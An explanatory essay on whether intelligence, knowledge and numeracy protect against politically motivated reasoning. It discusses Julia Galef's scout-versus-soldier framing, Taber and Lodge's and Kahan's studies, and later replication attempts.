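# Intelligence, Knowledge and Motivated Reasoning: Julia Galef's Claim That Being Smart Does Not Make You a Scout

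## What Galef claims about intelligence and knowledge

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that people steer, usually without noticing, towards a conclusion they want. Psychologists and political scientists have long asked whether intelligence, education or expert knowledge guards against it. Since the 2000s several researchers have reported that, contrary to common sense, people who know more or reason better are more prone to it on political questions. The main ones are Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who studied political knowledge, and Dan Kahan, who studied scientific knowledge and skill with numbers. Whether they were right affects how much to trust experts who care what the answer is, including those who disagree about the risks of AI.

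Julia Galef brought part of this research to a general audience in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). Galef hosts the podcast *Rationally Speaking* and in 2012 co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. She told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)* (2021) that she had assumed people would reason better once someone taught them about cognitive biases and logical fallacies. She changed her mind after several years of trying. She noticed people on internet forums who accused others of bias and fallacy but never checked their own reasoning for them. She came to think that people were held back mainly by a lack of motivation to use their skill to find things out.

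### Soldiers and scouts

Galef explains motivated reasoning through two questions, which *Book Review*, a chapter-by-chapter account on the discussion site The Motte of her book, quotes in full. When people want something to be true, they ask "Can I believe this?" and look for an excuse to accept it. When they don't want it to be true, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for an excuse to reject it. The second question sets a higher standard, and since almost any claim has both something in its favour and some weak spot, the first nearly always gets a yes and the second a no. A person can reason this way for years using real evidence and decent arguments, without telling a lie or committing a textbook fallacy.

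Galef's opening case is Alfred Dreyfus, the only Jewish officer on the French army's general staff, whom the army convicted of spying for Germany in the 1890s. As she tells the story on The Jordan Harbinger Show, the investigators accepted their in-house analyst's opinion that Dreyfus's handwriting matched an incriminating memo. They rejected the contrary opinion of an outside analyst because he worked for the Bank of France, which employed many Jews. When a search of Dreyfus's home turned up nothing, they concluded that he had hidden the evidence well. Colonel Georges Picquart, who later took over the department, was also antisemitic and disliked Dreyfus, but he found the case flimsy, said so, and kept challenging it even after the army jailed him. The army eventually exonerated Dreyfus.

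The investigators were in soldier mindset, Galef's name for motivated reasoning. It is the motivation to defend what one believes, or wants to be true, against any evidence that might threaten it. Picquart was in scout mindset, the motivation to see things as they are rather than as one wishes they were. For example, a scout may hope there is a bridge across a river, but will only draw one on the map if it is there.

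Both terms describe ways of deciding what to believe, and the same person moves between them. Galef's example is a financial trader who tests his assumptions about the market all day, then goes home and refuses to consider that anything might be wrong in his relationships. Neither definition mentions ability, so whether clever or learned people spend more of their time as scouts is an empirical question.

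### The argument of chapter 4

Chapter 4, "Signs of a Scout", is about the poor reasons people have for thinking they are scouts. One is that they feel objective. Galef cites the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who defended his friend Jeffrey Epstein in an interview. Krauss said that he judged things as a scientist, on empirical evidence, and had only ever seen Epstein with women aged 19 to 23. Galef thinks Krauss trusted Epstein over the women who accused him and the investigators who confirmed their accounts. She thinks feeling objective can do harm, because the more objective people believe they are, the less inclined they are to question their own intuitions.

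Being smart and knowledgeable is also a poor reason to consider yourself a scout. Galef looks at conduct instead and lists five signs. Scouts tell other people when they realise those people were right, take personal criticism well and act on it, try to prove themselves wrong, take precautions against fooling themselves, and seek out good critics of their ideas. In *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes her as adding that perhaps the biggest sign is whether a person can point to occasions when they were in soldier mindset.

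One of the book's cases, which Scott Alexander retells in a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, shows that such conduct takes little brilliance. The scientist Bethany Brookshire complained online that men addressed her in emails as "Ms." while women wrote "Dr.", and the post went viral. She was then willing to check her claim by counting through hundreds of old emails. She found that men had used "Dr." more often than women had, and published a second post to say so.

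The case against intelligence and knowledge as signs of a scout comes down to a short argument:

1. If knowledge and reasoning ability made people impartial, then people with more of both should converge on the truth, wherever it lies.
2. On human-caused global warming, Americans with more of both diverge along political lines.
3. So knowledge and reasoning ability do not by themselves make people impartial.

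Galef supports the second premise with a survey by Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School. Among people with the lowest scores on his scale of scientific knowledge and reasoning, about a third of both liberals and conservatives believed in human-caused warming. Among those with the highest scores, nearly all liberals and a fifth of conservatives did. Galef calls what the scale measures "scientific intelligence"; Kahan labels it "Ordinary Science Intelligence" in his slides for the National Academies.

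Readers often confuse this survey with a different study by Kahan and colleagues, the motivated numeracy experiment, which tested whether people good with numbers would misread a table of data when the correct reading went against their politics. The difference matters for what Galef can conclude, because such an experiment shows how people handle new evidence, whereas a survey records only the opinions they have already formed.

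That leaves some gaps in the argument. Galef writes of what happens "as people become better informed", but a survey compares different people at one moment rather than following them as they learn. The knowledge tested was also general. In *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, she told the physicist and podcast host Sean Carroll that the test included simple logic puzzles and questions about what the atmosphere consists of. A person could do well on those without having read anything about the climate. Polarization, the distance between the beliefs of opposing groups, also does not prove bad reasoning. It can grow because each side trusts different sources and better-read people have taken in more from theirs.

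Kahan himself doubts that the answers are straightforward reports of belief. In *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, he argues that what people say they believe about climate change serves two ends. One is learning what science knows, and the other has to do with who they are and which group they belong to.

Even so, the modest conclusion still holds. Nearly all of one well-informed group holds a view that four-fifths of another well-informed group does not, so most people in at least one group have not reached the right answer despite their knowledge. Because the split follows politics, motive is an obvious possible cause.

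### Three claims in one

People who cite this research tend not to distinguish between three claims that differ in what they imply about sophistication. Sophistication here means the abilities and knowledge that these studies measure: political knowledge, science literacy, numeracy (the ability and disposition to use quantitative information correctly) and cognitive reflection (the disposition to check a first intuition before answering).

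- **The insufficiency claim:** sophistication does not guarantee impartial reasoning.
- **The independence claim:** sophisticated people are about as biased as everyone else.
- **The amplification claim:** sophisticated people are more biased than others on questions where they have a side.

Football supporters illustrate the difference. Suppose a supporter watches 100 disputed incidents from their own club's matches and says what the referee should have given, and a neutral panel has already settled the right answers. The number of mistakes in the club's favour minus the number against it is a rough measure of the supporter's bias. The table compares an ordinary supporter with one who has trained as a referee, under three invented sets of results.

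| Supporter | Mistakes for the club | Mistakes against it | Bias | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Trained, and training reduces bias | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Trained, and training leaves bias alone | 12 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Trained, and training increases bias | 16 | 1 | 15 | 17 |

If training reduces a supporter's bias from 10 to 4, the insufficiency claim is true, because the supporter still leans towards the club, but the independence claim is false. If bias stays at 10, the independence claim is true and the amplification claim is false. The amplification claim is true only if bias rises, here to 15. The insufficiency claim is true in all three cases, which makes it by far the easiest to establish, since one learned partisan is enough. The other two are claims about averages, so to support them researchers have to measure and compare bias in people at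 different levels of sophistication.

In the last column, the trained supporter makes fewer mistakes than the untrained one in every row, including the row where training makes the bias worse, because knowing the rules removes many errors that have nothing to do with loyalty. None of the three claims is that clever or knowledgeable people are less accurate overall. In Galef's own figures, the most knowledgeable Americans are the most divided over human-caused warming, but they are also right more often. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the share who accept it would rise from about 33 percent at the bottom of Kahan's scale to about 60 percent at the top.

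All three claims have had serious defenders. The title of a 2008 paper by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, "On the failure of intelligence to predict myside bias and one-sided bias", comes close to stating the independence claim. Myside bias is the habit of judging evidence and arguments in favour of one's own side. The paper is listed in the references of *Key Insight*, a page from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. Taber and Lodge made the amplification claim for political knowledge, and Kahan made it for numeracy.

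### Which claim Galef makes

Galef mostly makes the insufficiency claim. She told Greenberg that knowing how to reason is "more sort of necessary than sufficient", and in the interview with Carroll she defended what she called the "weaker claim", that knowledge of a subject "does not protect you from motivated reasoning on that subject". This could mean that knowledge gives incomplete protection or none at all. If she means none, she has moved to the independence claim, which a survey of opinions about the climate can't establish. But she goes on to say that experts wrongly assume their reasoning will be objective and their answers all correct, and the insufficiency claim is enough to refute that assumption.

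Galef has also gone further, saying in a line Carroll quotes that our judgment "isn't limited by knowledge nearly as much as it's limited by attitude". To test this, a researcher would have to measure both knowledge and attitude in the same people. One candidate measure of attitude is the psychologist Jonathan Baron's scale of actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. Galef mentions the scale but points out that it records people's views on how one ought to think, not how they actually think. Kahan's climate survey, as she describes it, includes no such measure.

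Some people have taken her to be making a stronger claim. Kling writes that high intelligence and a good education are "no assurance" of scout mindset, which is the insufficiency claim, but then adds that they make a person better able to operate as a soldier and cling to incorrect views. Readers can easily draw that inference from Galef's own imagery. She describes knowledge and thinking skill to Carroll as a tool that people can point at the truth or use to build airtight defences of whatever they already want to believe. A better tool should build a better defence, but a bad defence is often enough to keep a belief, and then the extra skill makes no difference to how biased a person is.

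When Carroll raises the survey, whose chart Galef calls the "graph of despair", she rejects the popular interpretation that being smarter makes people better at defending what they want to believe. She suspects Kahan has sometimes endorsed that interpretation. He has also argued, in Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth*, that supplying information alone could even backfire in a society that has failed to cultivate curiosity. Galef thinks a more mundane explanation is likelier. People who know a lot of science tend to have more education, educated people tend to care more about politics, and people who care about politics know what their side is supposed to think and want to think it. People who score low on the scale mostly aren't engaged enough in politics to do this.

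If this explanation is right, sophisticated people are still more biased about the climate, but because more of them have a side to defend, not because sophistication causes bias. The amplification claim would then be accurate as a description of who is biased, but not as an account of the cause. The two explanations call for different remedies and make different predictions. If skill causes the bias, then among people who care equally about politics, the more skilled should still be more biased. If engagement causes it, the gap should shrink or vanish. Carroll thought both explanations plausible and said he would like to see data that controlled for political engagement.

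## The studies that linked ability to bias

Some data on Carroll's question already existed. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, measured how much people knew about politics and how strongly they felt about an issue, and expected each to increase bias. Strong feelings would give people a motive to reject opposing arguments, and knowledge would help them do it. A supporter of gun control who knows little may dislike an argument from the National Rifle Association (NRA) but have no answer to it. One who knows a lot can think of a counterexample or a reason to doubt the figures, and come away believing she has weighed the argument fairly. Taber and Lodge described this knowledge as "ammunition" and called the predicted result a sophistication effect, which is the amplification claim applied to political knowledge.

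### Knowledge as ammunition

Taber and Lodge ran two laboratory studies, with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University. Each student did one task on gun control and another on affirmative action. In the first task, a computer displayed a grid of 16 hidden arguments, labeled only by the group each came from, and the student chose eight to read. In the second, students rated the strength of eight arguments on the other issue, four on each side, while the computer timed them. Taber and Lodge asked the students to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students. They measured the students' attitudes before and after each task. They also gave a 17-item test of political knowledge, with questions such as what share of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto, and compared students who scored in the top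 and bottom thirds.

The most knowledgeable third behaved much as predicted. They took 70 to 75 percent of their arguments from like-minded groups. For example, knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control opened about six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side. In the rating task, students as a whole spent only a second or two longer on arguments against their own side. Knowledgeable students and those with strong feelings spent 4 to 7 seconds longer, an increase of 25 to 50 percent. In the second study, the students also wrote down their thoughts. They had more thoughts about opposing arguments, nearly all of them critical, and this pattern was stronger among the knowledgeable.

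Their attitudes also became more extreme. Taber and Lodge fitted a line predicting each student's final position from the starting one. A slope above 1 means that the students moved further apart. For the most knowledgeable third, the slope was 1.268 after they had all rated the same arguments on affirmative action. Two of these students who began 10 points apart on a 100-point scale would typically finish nearly 13 points apart.

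The slope for the least knowledgeable third on the same task was 1.195, and the difference between the two groups is well within the margin of error. The contrast was much clearer when students chose what to read about affirmative action, at 1.330 for the knowledgeable students against 0.933 for the least knowledgeable, but the knowledgeable students had then read a more one-sided set of arguments. Someone who reads six arguments for a view and two against it may move towards it without misjudging any of them, in which case the bias lies in the choice of reading.

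The strength ratings are a more direct test of whether knowledgeable people judge evidence less fairly. The table shows how closely the students' ratings followed their own position on the issue, where 0 means not at all.

| Study and issue | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, affirmative action | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Study 2, affirmative action | 0.26 | 0.51 |
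| Study 1, gun control | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Study 2, gun control | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The knowledgeable students were more biased about affirmative action in both studies. On gun control, the two groups were about equally biased in the first study, and the effect of knowledge was only marginally significant in the second. Each figure also comes from about 20 students, so a handful of unusual people could change it.

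Taber and Lodge also measured knowledge rather than assigning it, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Students who know how Congress overrides a veto probably also follow politics more closely and care more about who wins. How strongly they feel about one issue captures only part of that broader interest. Taber and Lodge say that less knowledgeable people lack both the motivation and the ability to defend their attitudes, which concedes part of Galef's explanation. Their results show that politically knowledgeable students were often more biased, but not that knowledge caused the difference.

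### What a survey leaves out

Kahan's climate survey covered far more people, but it recorded only their opinions, not how they had reached them. Galef saw liberals and conservatives in the survey diverge as science scores rose. *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* gives similar results for about 2,000 Americans interviewed in 2014. Kahan estimated that a liberal Democrat with an average science score had close to an 80 percent chance of accepting human-caused warming, and a conservative Republican with the same score less than 20 percent. For people who scored higher than about five-sixths of the population, the figures were 90 and 13 percent.

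Other surveys have found much the same. McCright and Dunlap analysed ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011). Liberals and Democrats with more education were more likely to accept the scientific consensus on climate change, but education had a weaker or negative effect among conservatives and Republicans.

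None of these surveys can show whether a well-read conservative found fault with every study she disliked, trusted misleading sources, or just agreed with her friends.

According to Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, right-leaning people with higher science comprehension are more likely to say that scientists agree on human-caused climate change, but less likely to believe in it themselves. This counts against the idea that well-read conservatives have talked themselves out of noticing what scientists think. Kahan found something similar with evolution. Religious Americans were much less likely than others to agree that human beings developed from earlier species of animals, but the gap disappeared when he put "According to the theory of evolution" in front of the statement. Many of them evidently knew what the theory says and did not accept it.

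The kind of knowledge also seems to matter. In Scientific American's *People Furthest Apart on Climate Views Are Often the Most Educated*, the climate communication researcher John Cook says that people who better understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet do not show this polarization.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Researchers can study how people reason by giving them identical new evidence and varying only whether they will like what it shows. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) did this with 1,111 American adults in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. Each participant saw a small table of invented results. The table showed some participants whether a new skin cream made rashes better or worse, and others whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns made crime fall or rise. The numbers were always the same, but the researchers swapped the column headings for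 half the participants, which reversed the right answer.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024), which later reused the task with mixed results, gives the numbers for one version of the gun problem. The last column of the table shows the percentages that participants had to work out for themselves.

| Cities | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
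|---|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban and in 107 of the 128 cities without one. The right answer is that cities with a ban did better, because crime was less likely to rise there.

Most people take one of two shortcuts instead. Some read along the top row, see that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in only 75, and conclude that bans increase crime. They ignore the cities without a ban, where the results were even worse. Others read down the first column and see that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban but only 107 without. They overlook that more than twice as many cities had a ban. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Across all versions of the problem, 59 percent of participants got it wrong, compared with the 50 percent expected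 from guessing.

Numeracy helped people a great deal with the skin cream problem. Among the top tenth of scorers on a nine-question numeracy test, 75 percent got it right, whatever their politics. Only 57 percent of the top tenth got the gun problem right, and their politics affected how well they did. For liberal Democrats, the congenial answer, meaning the one that suits their side, was that gun bans reduce crime, and for conservative Republicans it was that bans increase crime.

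Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who answered three. Among the highly numerate, partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it fit their politics than partisans on the other side were. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. The gap was 20 points wider among the highly numerate, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points.

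The gap was wider because numeracy helped more when the right answer suited people's politics. In that case, highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely to find the answer than less numerate ones, and highly numerate liberals were 32 points more likely. When the right answer went against their politics, the advantage was only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

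This is an unusual kind of amplification. In the football example, training might cut a supporter's mistakes against the club from 10 to 2 but leave the 20 mistakes in its favour unchanged. The supporter's bias would rise from 10 to 18, while total mistakes would fall from 30 to 22. The journalist Ezra Klein wrote of Kahan's findings, "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them". This is right in the sense that highly numerate people did worse on guns than on skin cream. But they did no worse on guns than less numerate people, even when the right answer was unwelcome.

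Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to selective effort. The table above initially seems to show that bans increase crime. A liberal doesn't want this to be true, so she looks harder and, if she is good with numbers, finds that the table shows the opposite. A conservative already has the answer he wants, so he stops. In Galef's terms, the liberal asks "Must I believe this?" and correctly finds that she need not. Less numerate partisans did worse than numerate ones even when the right answer suited their politics, so participants weren't simply ticking their party's answer, which takes no skill.

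This mechanism differs from Taber and Lodge's. Their knowledgeable students used what they knew to find fault with arguments they disliked, whether or not the arguments were good. The numerate liberal in Kahan's experiment uses her skill to correct her mistaken first impression. The experiment gives no sign that numeracy helps people reject sound evidence, but participants had little opportunity to do so because they were asked only what the results showed.

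Surprisingly, people with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to get the gun problem right when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when they showed that it decreased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban not to work. If so, prior expectations affect how carefully people read a table, and some of the partisan gap may come from what each side already believed rather than what it wanted to believe.

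### Why such reasoning might pay

Kahan calls the motive he sees at work identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. He argues that it often serves the individual. A single voter or consumer has too little influence to affect the climate, so if she gets the science of climate change wrong, neither she nor anyone she cares about is worse off. But if she disagrees with her friends and colleagues about it, she may lose their trust and even her livelihood. She therefore benefits from treating evidence in whatever way keeps her on her group's side, and she can do this better if she reasons well. When everyone does it, the country can't agree on facts it needs to know, but nobody can fix that by changing their own mind.

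Kahan and colleagues say that the amplification claim applies to only a small number of subjects, because a question of fact first has to become a symbol of loyalty to one of several rival groups, and very few do. Americans aren't politically divided, for instance, over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections or over the health risks of mobile phone radiation. On questions like these, Kahan and colleagues expect people who understand science better to reach better conclusions.

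It would be a stretch to treat the argument from self-interest as evidence that people actually reason this way.

 

The weakest step concerns ability. Kahan and colleagues accept that people need no scientific skill to find out what their friends think and agree with them. They say that skilled people face pressure to find supporting evidence that their peers could not follow, but it isn't obvious why a person's standing would depend on finding it. Someone answering an online survey about invented cities also risks no friendships, so the habit would have to carry over from situations where something is at stake. Mistaken beliefs can also harm the people who hold them. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, point out that scepticism about covid vaccines became a mark of membership in some conservative groups, although refusing the vaccine could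 be fatal.

### Motivation to reason

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre raise a more basic objection, that selective effort isn't motivated reasoning as Kahan defines it. By his definition, people unconsciously fit their assessment of evidence to some goal other than truth, for example by giving unwelcome evidence less weight than it deserves. But the numerate liberal's politics gives her a motive to reason without distorting her reasoning. She does the same calculation she would do for the skin cream, and gets it right.

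Kahan and colleagues think the numerate conservative stops at the first glance because nothing threatens his identity, so he has no reason to go on. But the skin cream table doesn't threaten anyone's identity either, and highly numerate people often work it out. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people may stop early on the gun problem because they are afraid of finding evidence against their side. If so, they are avoiding evidence rather than misjudging it, like someone who won't read the other side's newspaper.

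The objection succeeds against Kahan's claim that the wider gap among numerate people is special evidence for identity-protective cognition. If the gap could arise because people calculate correctly but only when they feel like it, then it doesn't show that they distort evidence. The objection weakens Galef's claim much less. A scientist who looks for errors only in results she dislikes will end up with too many results she likes, even if every correction she makes is sound. Galef's two questions describe this uneven standard.

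The objection also doesn't apply to an earlier experiment in which people judged the same evidence differently. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, gave 1,750 American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5, and only 13 percent got this right. Kahan then told some participants that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and told others that climate sceptics do. Participants then said whether they thought the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Both liberals and conservatives rated it as better evidence when they were told that their own side scored higher.

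Whether reflective people did this more depended on what Kahan had told them. Among those told that sceptics score higher, liberals and conservatives who had solved two problems were 28 points further apart in their verdicts on the test than those who had solved none, with a margin of error of 19. Among those told that believers score higher, the difference was only 8 points, with a margin of error of 11. Kahan had expected reflective people to be more biased in both groups, because they would be quicker to see what the finding implied about their side. The second result may have been weaker because even the people in that group who had solved no problems were sharply divided.

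## What later tests found

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* that they had failed to replicate Kahan's motivated numeracy effect. They gave 76 undergraduates at Brown University nine sets of invented results to interpret, six of them on political subjects. The students did better when the right answer suited their politics, but the more numerate students were no more biased than the rest. Among students who answered without help, the more numerate half were 25 percentage points more accurate when the right answer suited their politics than when it conflicted with them. The gap was 26 points for the less numerate half.

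Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters objected in a 2017 paper, *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated*. They argued that small convenience samples, made up of people who are easy to recruit, can't test the effect, and that researchers need a large sample that reflects the range of ordinary Americans. They also reported repeating the experiment successfully with 1,596 people. Mark Brandt, writing on the website of Kahan's research group, explained why giving each student many problems doesn't make up for having few students. More problems help researchers compare one problem with another, but numeracy and politics vary between people, so researchers need more people to measure how the two interact.

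They were right about this study. The key analysis used only 55 students, a weakness Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged. Just 1 percent of the original 76 were conservative, which causes a further problem because in all three political problems that Ballarini and Sloman analysed, the answer liberals would like was that the policy had worked. A student who simply expects policies to work as intended would therefore look like a biased liberal.

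### A larger American sample

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed a study to meet Kahan and Peters's objection. They recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original experiment, from AmeriSpeak, a panel that represents the US population because its organisers choose members at random. Before the study, one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was representative enough, and Stagnaro and colleagues registered their plans. Each participant read one table, with the same numbers as in the original, about cities that had or hadn't adopted a policy on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

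Participants showed partisan bias: they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer was congenial. But numeracy helped about equally with both kinds of answer, with an estimated effect on accuracy of 0.111 for congenial results and 0.110 for uncongenial ones. Kahan had found that it helped much less when the right answer was uncongenial. The interaction, which tests his hypothesis directly by measuring how much the partisan gap changes as numeracy rises, was 0.002, with a p-value of 0.94. If numeracy had no effect on the gap, chance would produce a difference at least this large 94 percent of the time.

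On gun control, the original topic, the partisan gap was 19 points among people with below-median numeracy scores and only 2 points among those above the median, the opposite of Kahan's pattern. Only the taxation results resembled Kahan's. Neither pattern was statistically significant, and with about 470 people per topic, some variation like this is likely by chance. Still, the gun control result makes it hard to argue that the original effect failed to appear only because Stagnaro and colleagues added new topics.

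These results fit the independence claim much better than the amplification claim. More numerate people made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the difference between the two kinds did not change with numeracy.

### Other countries and other topics

Among the earlier tests, Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. Other researchers describe some of these studies differently, partly because their definitions of motivated numeracy vary. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, say they reproduced the effect, but Stagnaro and colleagues list their study as a failure.

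Connor and colleagues asked mostly British participants whether a table showed that stricter entry rules made immigrants more or less radical. Participants' political outlook affected how often they answered correctly, which Connor and colleagues call a motivated numeracy effect. But Kahan's distinctive claim was that numeracy widens the political gap, and they found no evidence of this (the interaction had p-values of 0.72 and 0.87 on their two measures of political outlook). Their study is weak evidence on its own, because they recruited fewer than half of the 1,600 people they had planned for and had everyone spend ten minutes researching online first. Their list of four earlier successes is also risky to rely on, because they define motivated numeracy so broadly that a study could count as a success by finding political bias without finding more of it among the numerate.

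The Swedish study *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) concludes that numerate people were less biased about whether refugees increase crime but more biased about whether gender quotas hurt company profits. In its main analysis, however, neither effect of numeracy on bias is statistically significant, even at the lenient 10 percent level. The safer conclusion is that numeracy made no clear difference on either topic.

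In their experiment, they also gave a random half of the participants only 45 seconds per problem. This tests the effect of careful thought better than comparing people by numeracy, which researchers can't assign at random. The time limit cut accuracy by about 18 points on refugees and 7 on quotas, but it didn't clearly change the gap between political camps. If careful thought were a major source of the bias, hurrying people should have reduced it noticeably.

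Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, separated bias from error by giving each British participant two invented studies. One found that stricter rules reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and the other found that they increased them. Some participants failed to notice that the studies disagreed and gave similar answers to both. More numerate participants made this mistake less often. But participants' answers were also biased towards their existing views of such rules, and numeracy was unrelated to the strength of this bias.

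The table lists these tests and several others. Nurse and Grant's Australian study is the only independent success that Stagnaro and colleagues recognise. Baker and colleagues used tables of varying difficulty, and Lind and colleagues ran an earlier Swedish study on refugees.

| Test | Participants | Topic | Were numerate people more biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596, US | Gun control | Yes |
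| Nurse and Grant | 504, Australia | Climate change | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,202, US | Several, including guns and climate change | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 746, mostly UK | Immigration rules | No |
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015, Sweden | Refugees and crime | No, less biased |
| Strömbäck and colleagues | 1,207, Sweden | Refugees and crime, gender quotas | No clear difference |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355, US | Five topics | No |
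| Hutmacher and colleagues | 556 and 1,198, UK | Emissions rules | No |

Stagnaro and colleagues describe the results of two further studies as mixed: Guay and Johnston (2022) and *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues. But Strömbäck and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2021 paper, say that it did not replicate Kahan's finding.

These studies should not count equally, since Connor's had 746 people and Stagnaro's had 2,355. The largest study is also the one that most closely meets the original authors' standard, and it did not find the effect. Kahan and Peters's successful replication is evidence on the other side, but it would be more persuasive if another American team had obtained the same result.

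### When the sum is easier

Kahan and colleagues attributed their result to selective effort, meaning that people work harder on a table when they dislike what it first seems to show. If so, bias should shrink when the right answer takes little effort to find. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, using two British experiments with about 1,000 people each. Participants read invented data on whether German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms saw more or less support for Islamic extremism. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale covering respect for authority, conservatism and traditional values.

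In the second experiment, 64 percent of high scorers answered correctly when the data showed that extremism had increased, but only 31 percent did when the data showed a decrease. Gustafsson and colleagues then showed participants the same table again with the percentages filled in, and the high scorers' figures changed to 64 and 62 percent. Among low scorers, who preferred the opposite answer, the gap fell from 19 points to 13. Some of this improvement could come from seeing the problem twice, because no group saw it again without the percentages. In the first experiment, participants got written instructions for the calculation instead, and their bias shrank only slightly.

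Ballarini and Sloman had found something similar. When they showed students the competing ways to interpret the data before asking for an answer, the gap among numerate students fell from 25 points to 3. But Baker and colleagues found that partisan bias persisted even with easier numbers. Their participants still had to work out for themselves which numbers to compare, which may be the step that people skip.

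Gustafsson and colleagues found no sign that numerate people leaned further towards their own side, although that test used only the 323 people at the two ends of the authoritarianism scale. Numerate people's accuracy did fall more when the problem was political. In the first experiment, 89 percent of highly numerate participants' answers were right on the skin cream problem and 68 percent on the prayer room problem, compared with 41 and 47 percent for the least numerate. Numerate people had more accuracy to lose, and they still did much better than the rest on the political problem.

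### Judging news and arguments

In all these experiments, people had to interpret numbers. Taber and Lodge asked students to choose and rate arguments, so a failure to replicate Kahan's result doesn't refute their sophistication effect. Knowing a lot about politics may help someone attack an argument even if being good with numbers doesn't make them more likely to misread a table.

Studies of how people judge news are closer to Taber and Lodge's work, though they measure cognitive reflection rather than political knowledge. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) had 504 people in the UK rate nearly 5,000 news messages between them. Participants favoured messages that suited their side. On political topics, the evidence pointed towards reflective people being less biased rather than more, but any relationship was probably small.

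By contrast, a preprint, *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation*, provides the best recent support for a limited amplification claim. It combines pooled data from existing studies with new experiments in the US and Greece. Reflective people showed more political bias when they judged "hard" news about policy, but not when they judged "soft" news, such as sensational or human-interest stories. In the pooled data, they were also better at telling true stories from false ones for both kinds of news. The link between reflection and bias is still a correlation, though, and people who reflect more may also follow policy more closely and have firmer views about which stories are likely to be true.

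Researchers can get around this problem by giving people knowledge instead of measuring what they already have. *Factual Knowledge can reduce Attitude Polarization* (2025), a later paper by Stagnaro, describes an experiment in which participants had an incentive to learn facts about gun control. As the title indicates, learning can bring opposing attitudes closer together. Taber and Lodge's "ammunition" account would predict the opposite, at least if people used their new facts mainly to defend their side.

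### Prior beliefs

Prior beliefs could produce what looks like motivated reasoning. Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80 percent chance that gun bans reduce crime, and Ben thinks the chance is 20 percent. Both read a study reporting that bans reduce crime. They agree that half of such studies are sound and always get the right answer, while the other half are worthless and report either answer equally often.

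Out of 100 such studies, Anna expects 50 to be sound, and 40 of those to report that bans work. She expects 25 of the 50 worthless ones to report the same. So she thinks the study in front of her has a 40 in 65 chance of being sound, or 62 percent. Ben also expects 25 worthless studies to report that bans work, but only 10 sound ones, so he thinks the chance is 10 in 35, or 29 percent. They judge the same study very differently, but neither has made a mistake or cares what the answer is.

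If knowledgeable people have firmer beliefs, they will disagree even more. If Anna had been 95 percent sure that bans work and Ben 5 percent sure, they would have rated the study's chance of being sound at 66 and 9 percent. A researcher who knew only their politics could easily conclude that knowledge had made them more biased. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made this general argument in a 2021 paper, *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. It applies well to Kahan's experiment with the Cognitive Reflection Test. Someone who already thinks climate sceptics are closed-minded has a reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics do better.

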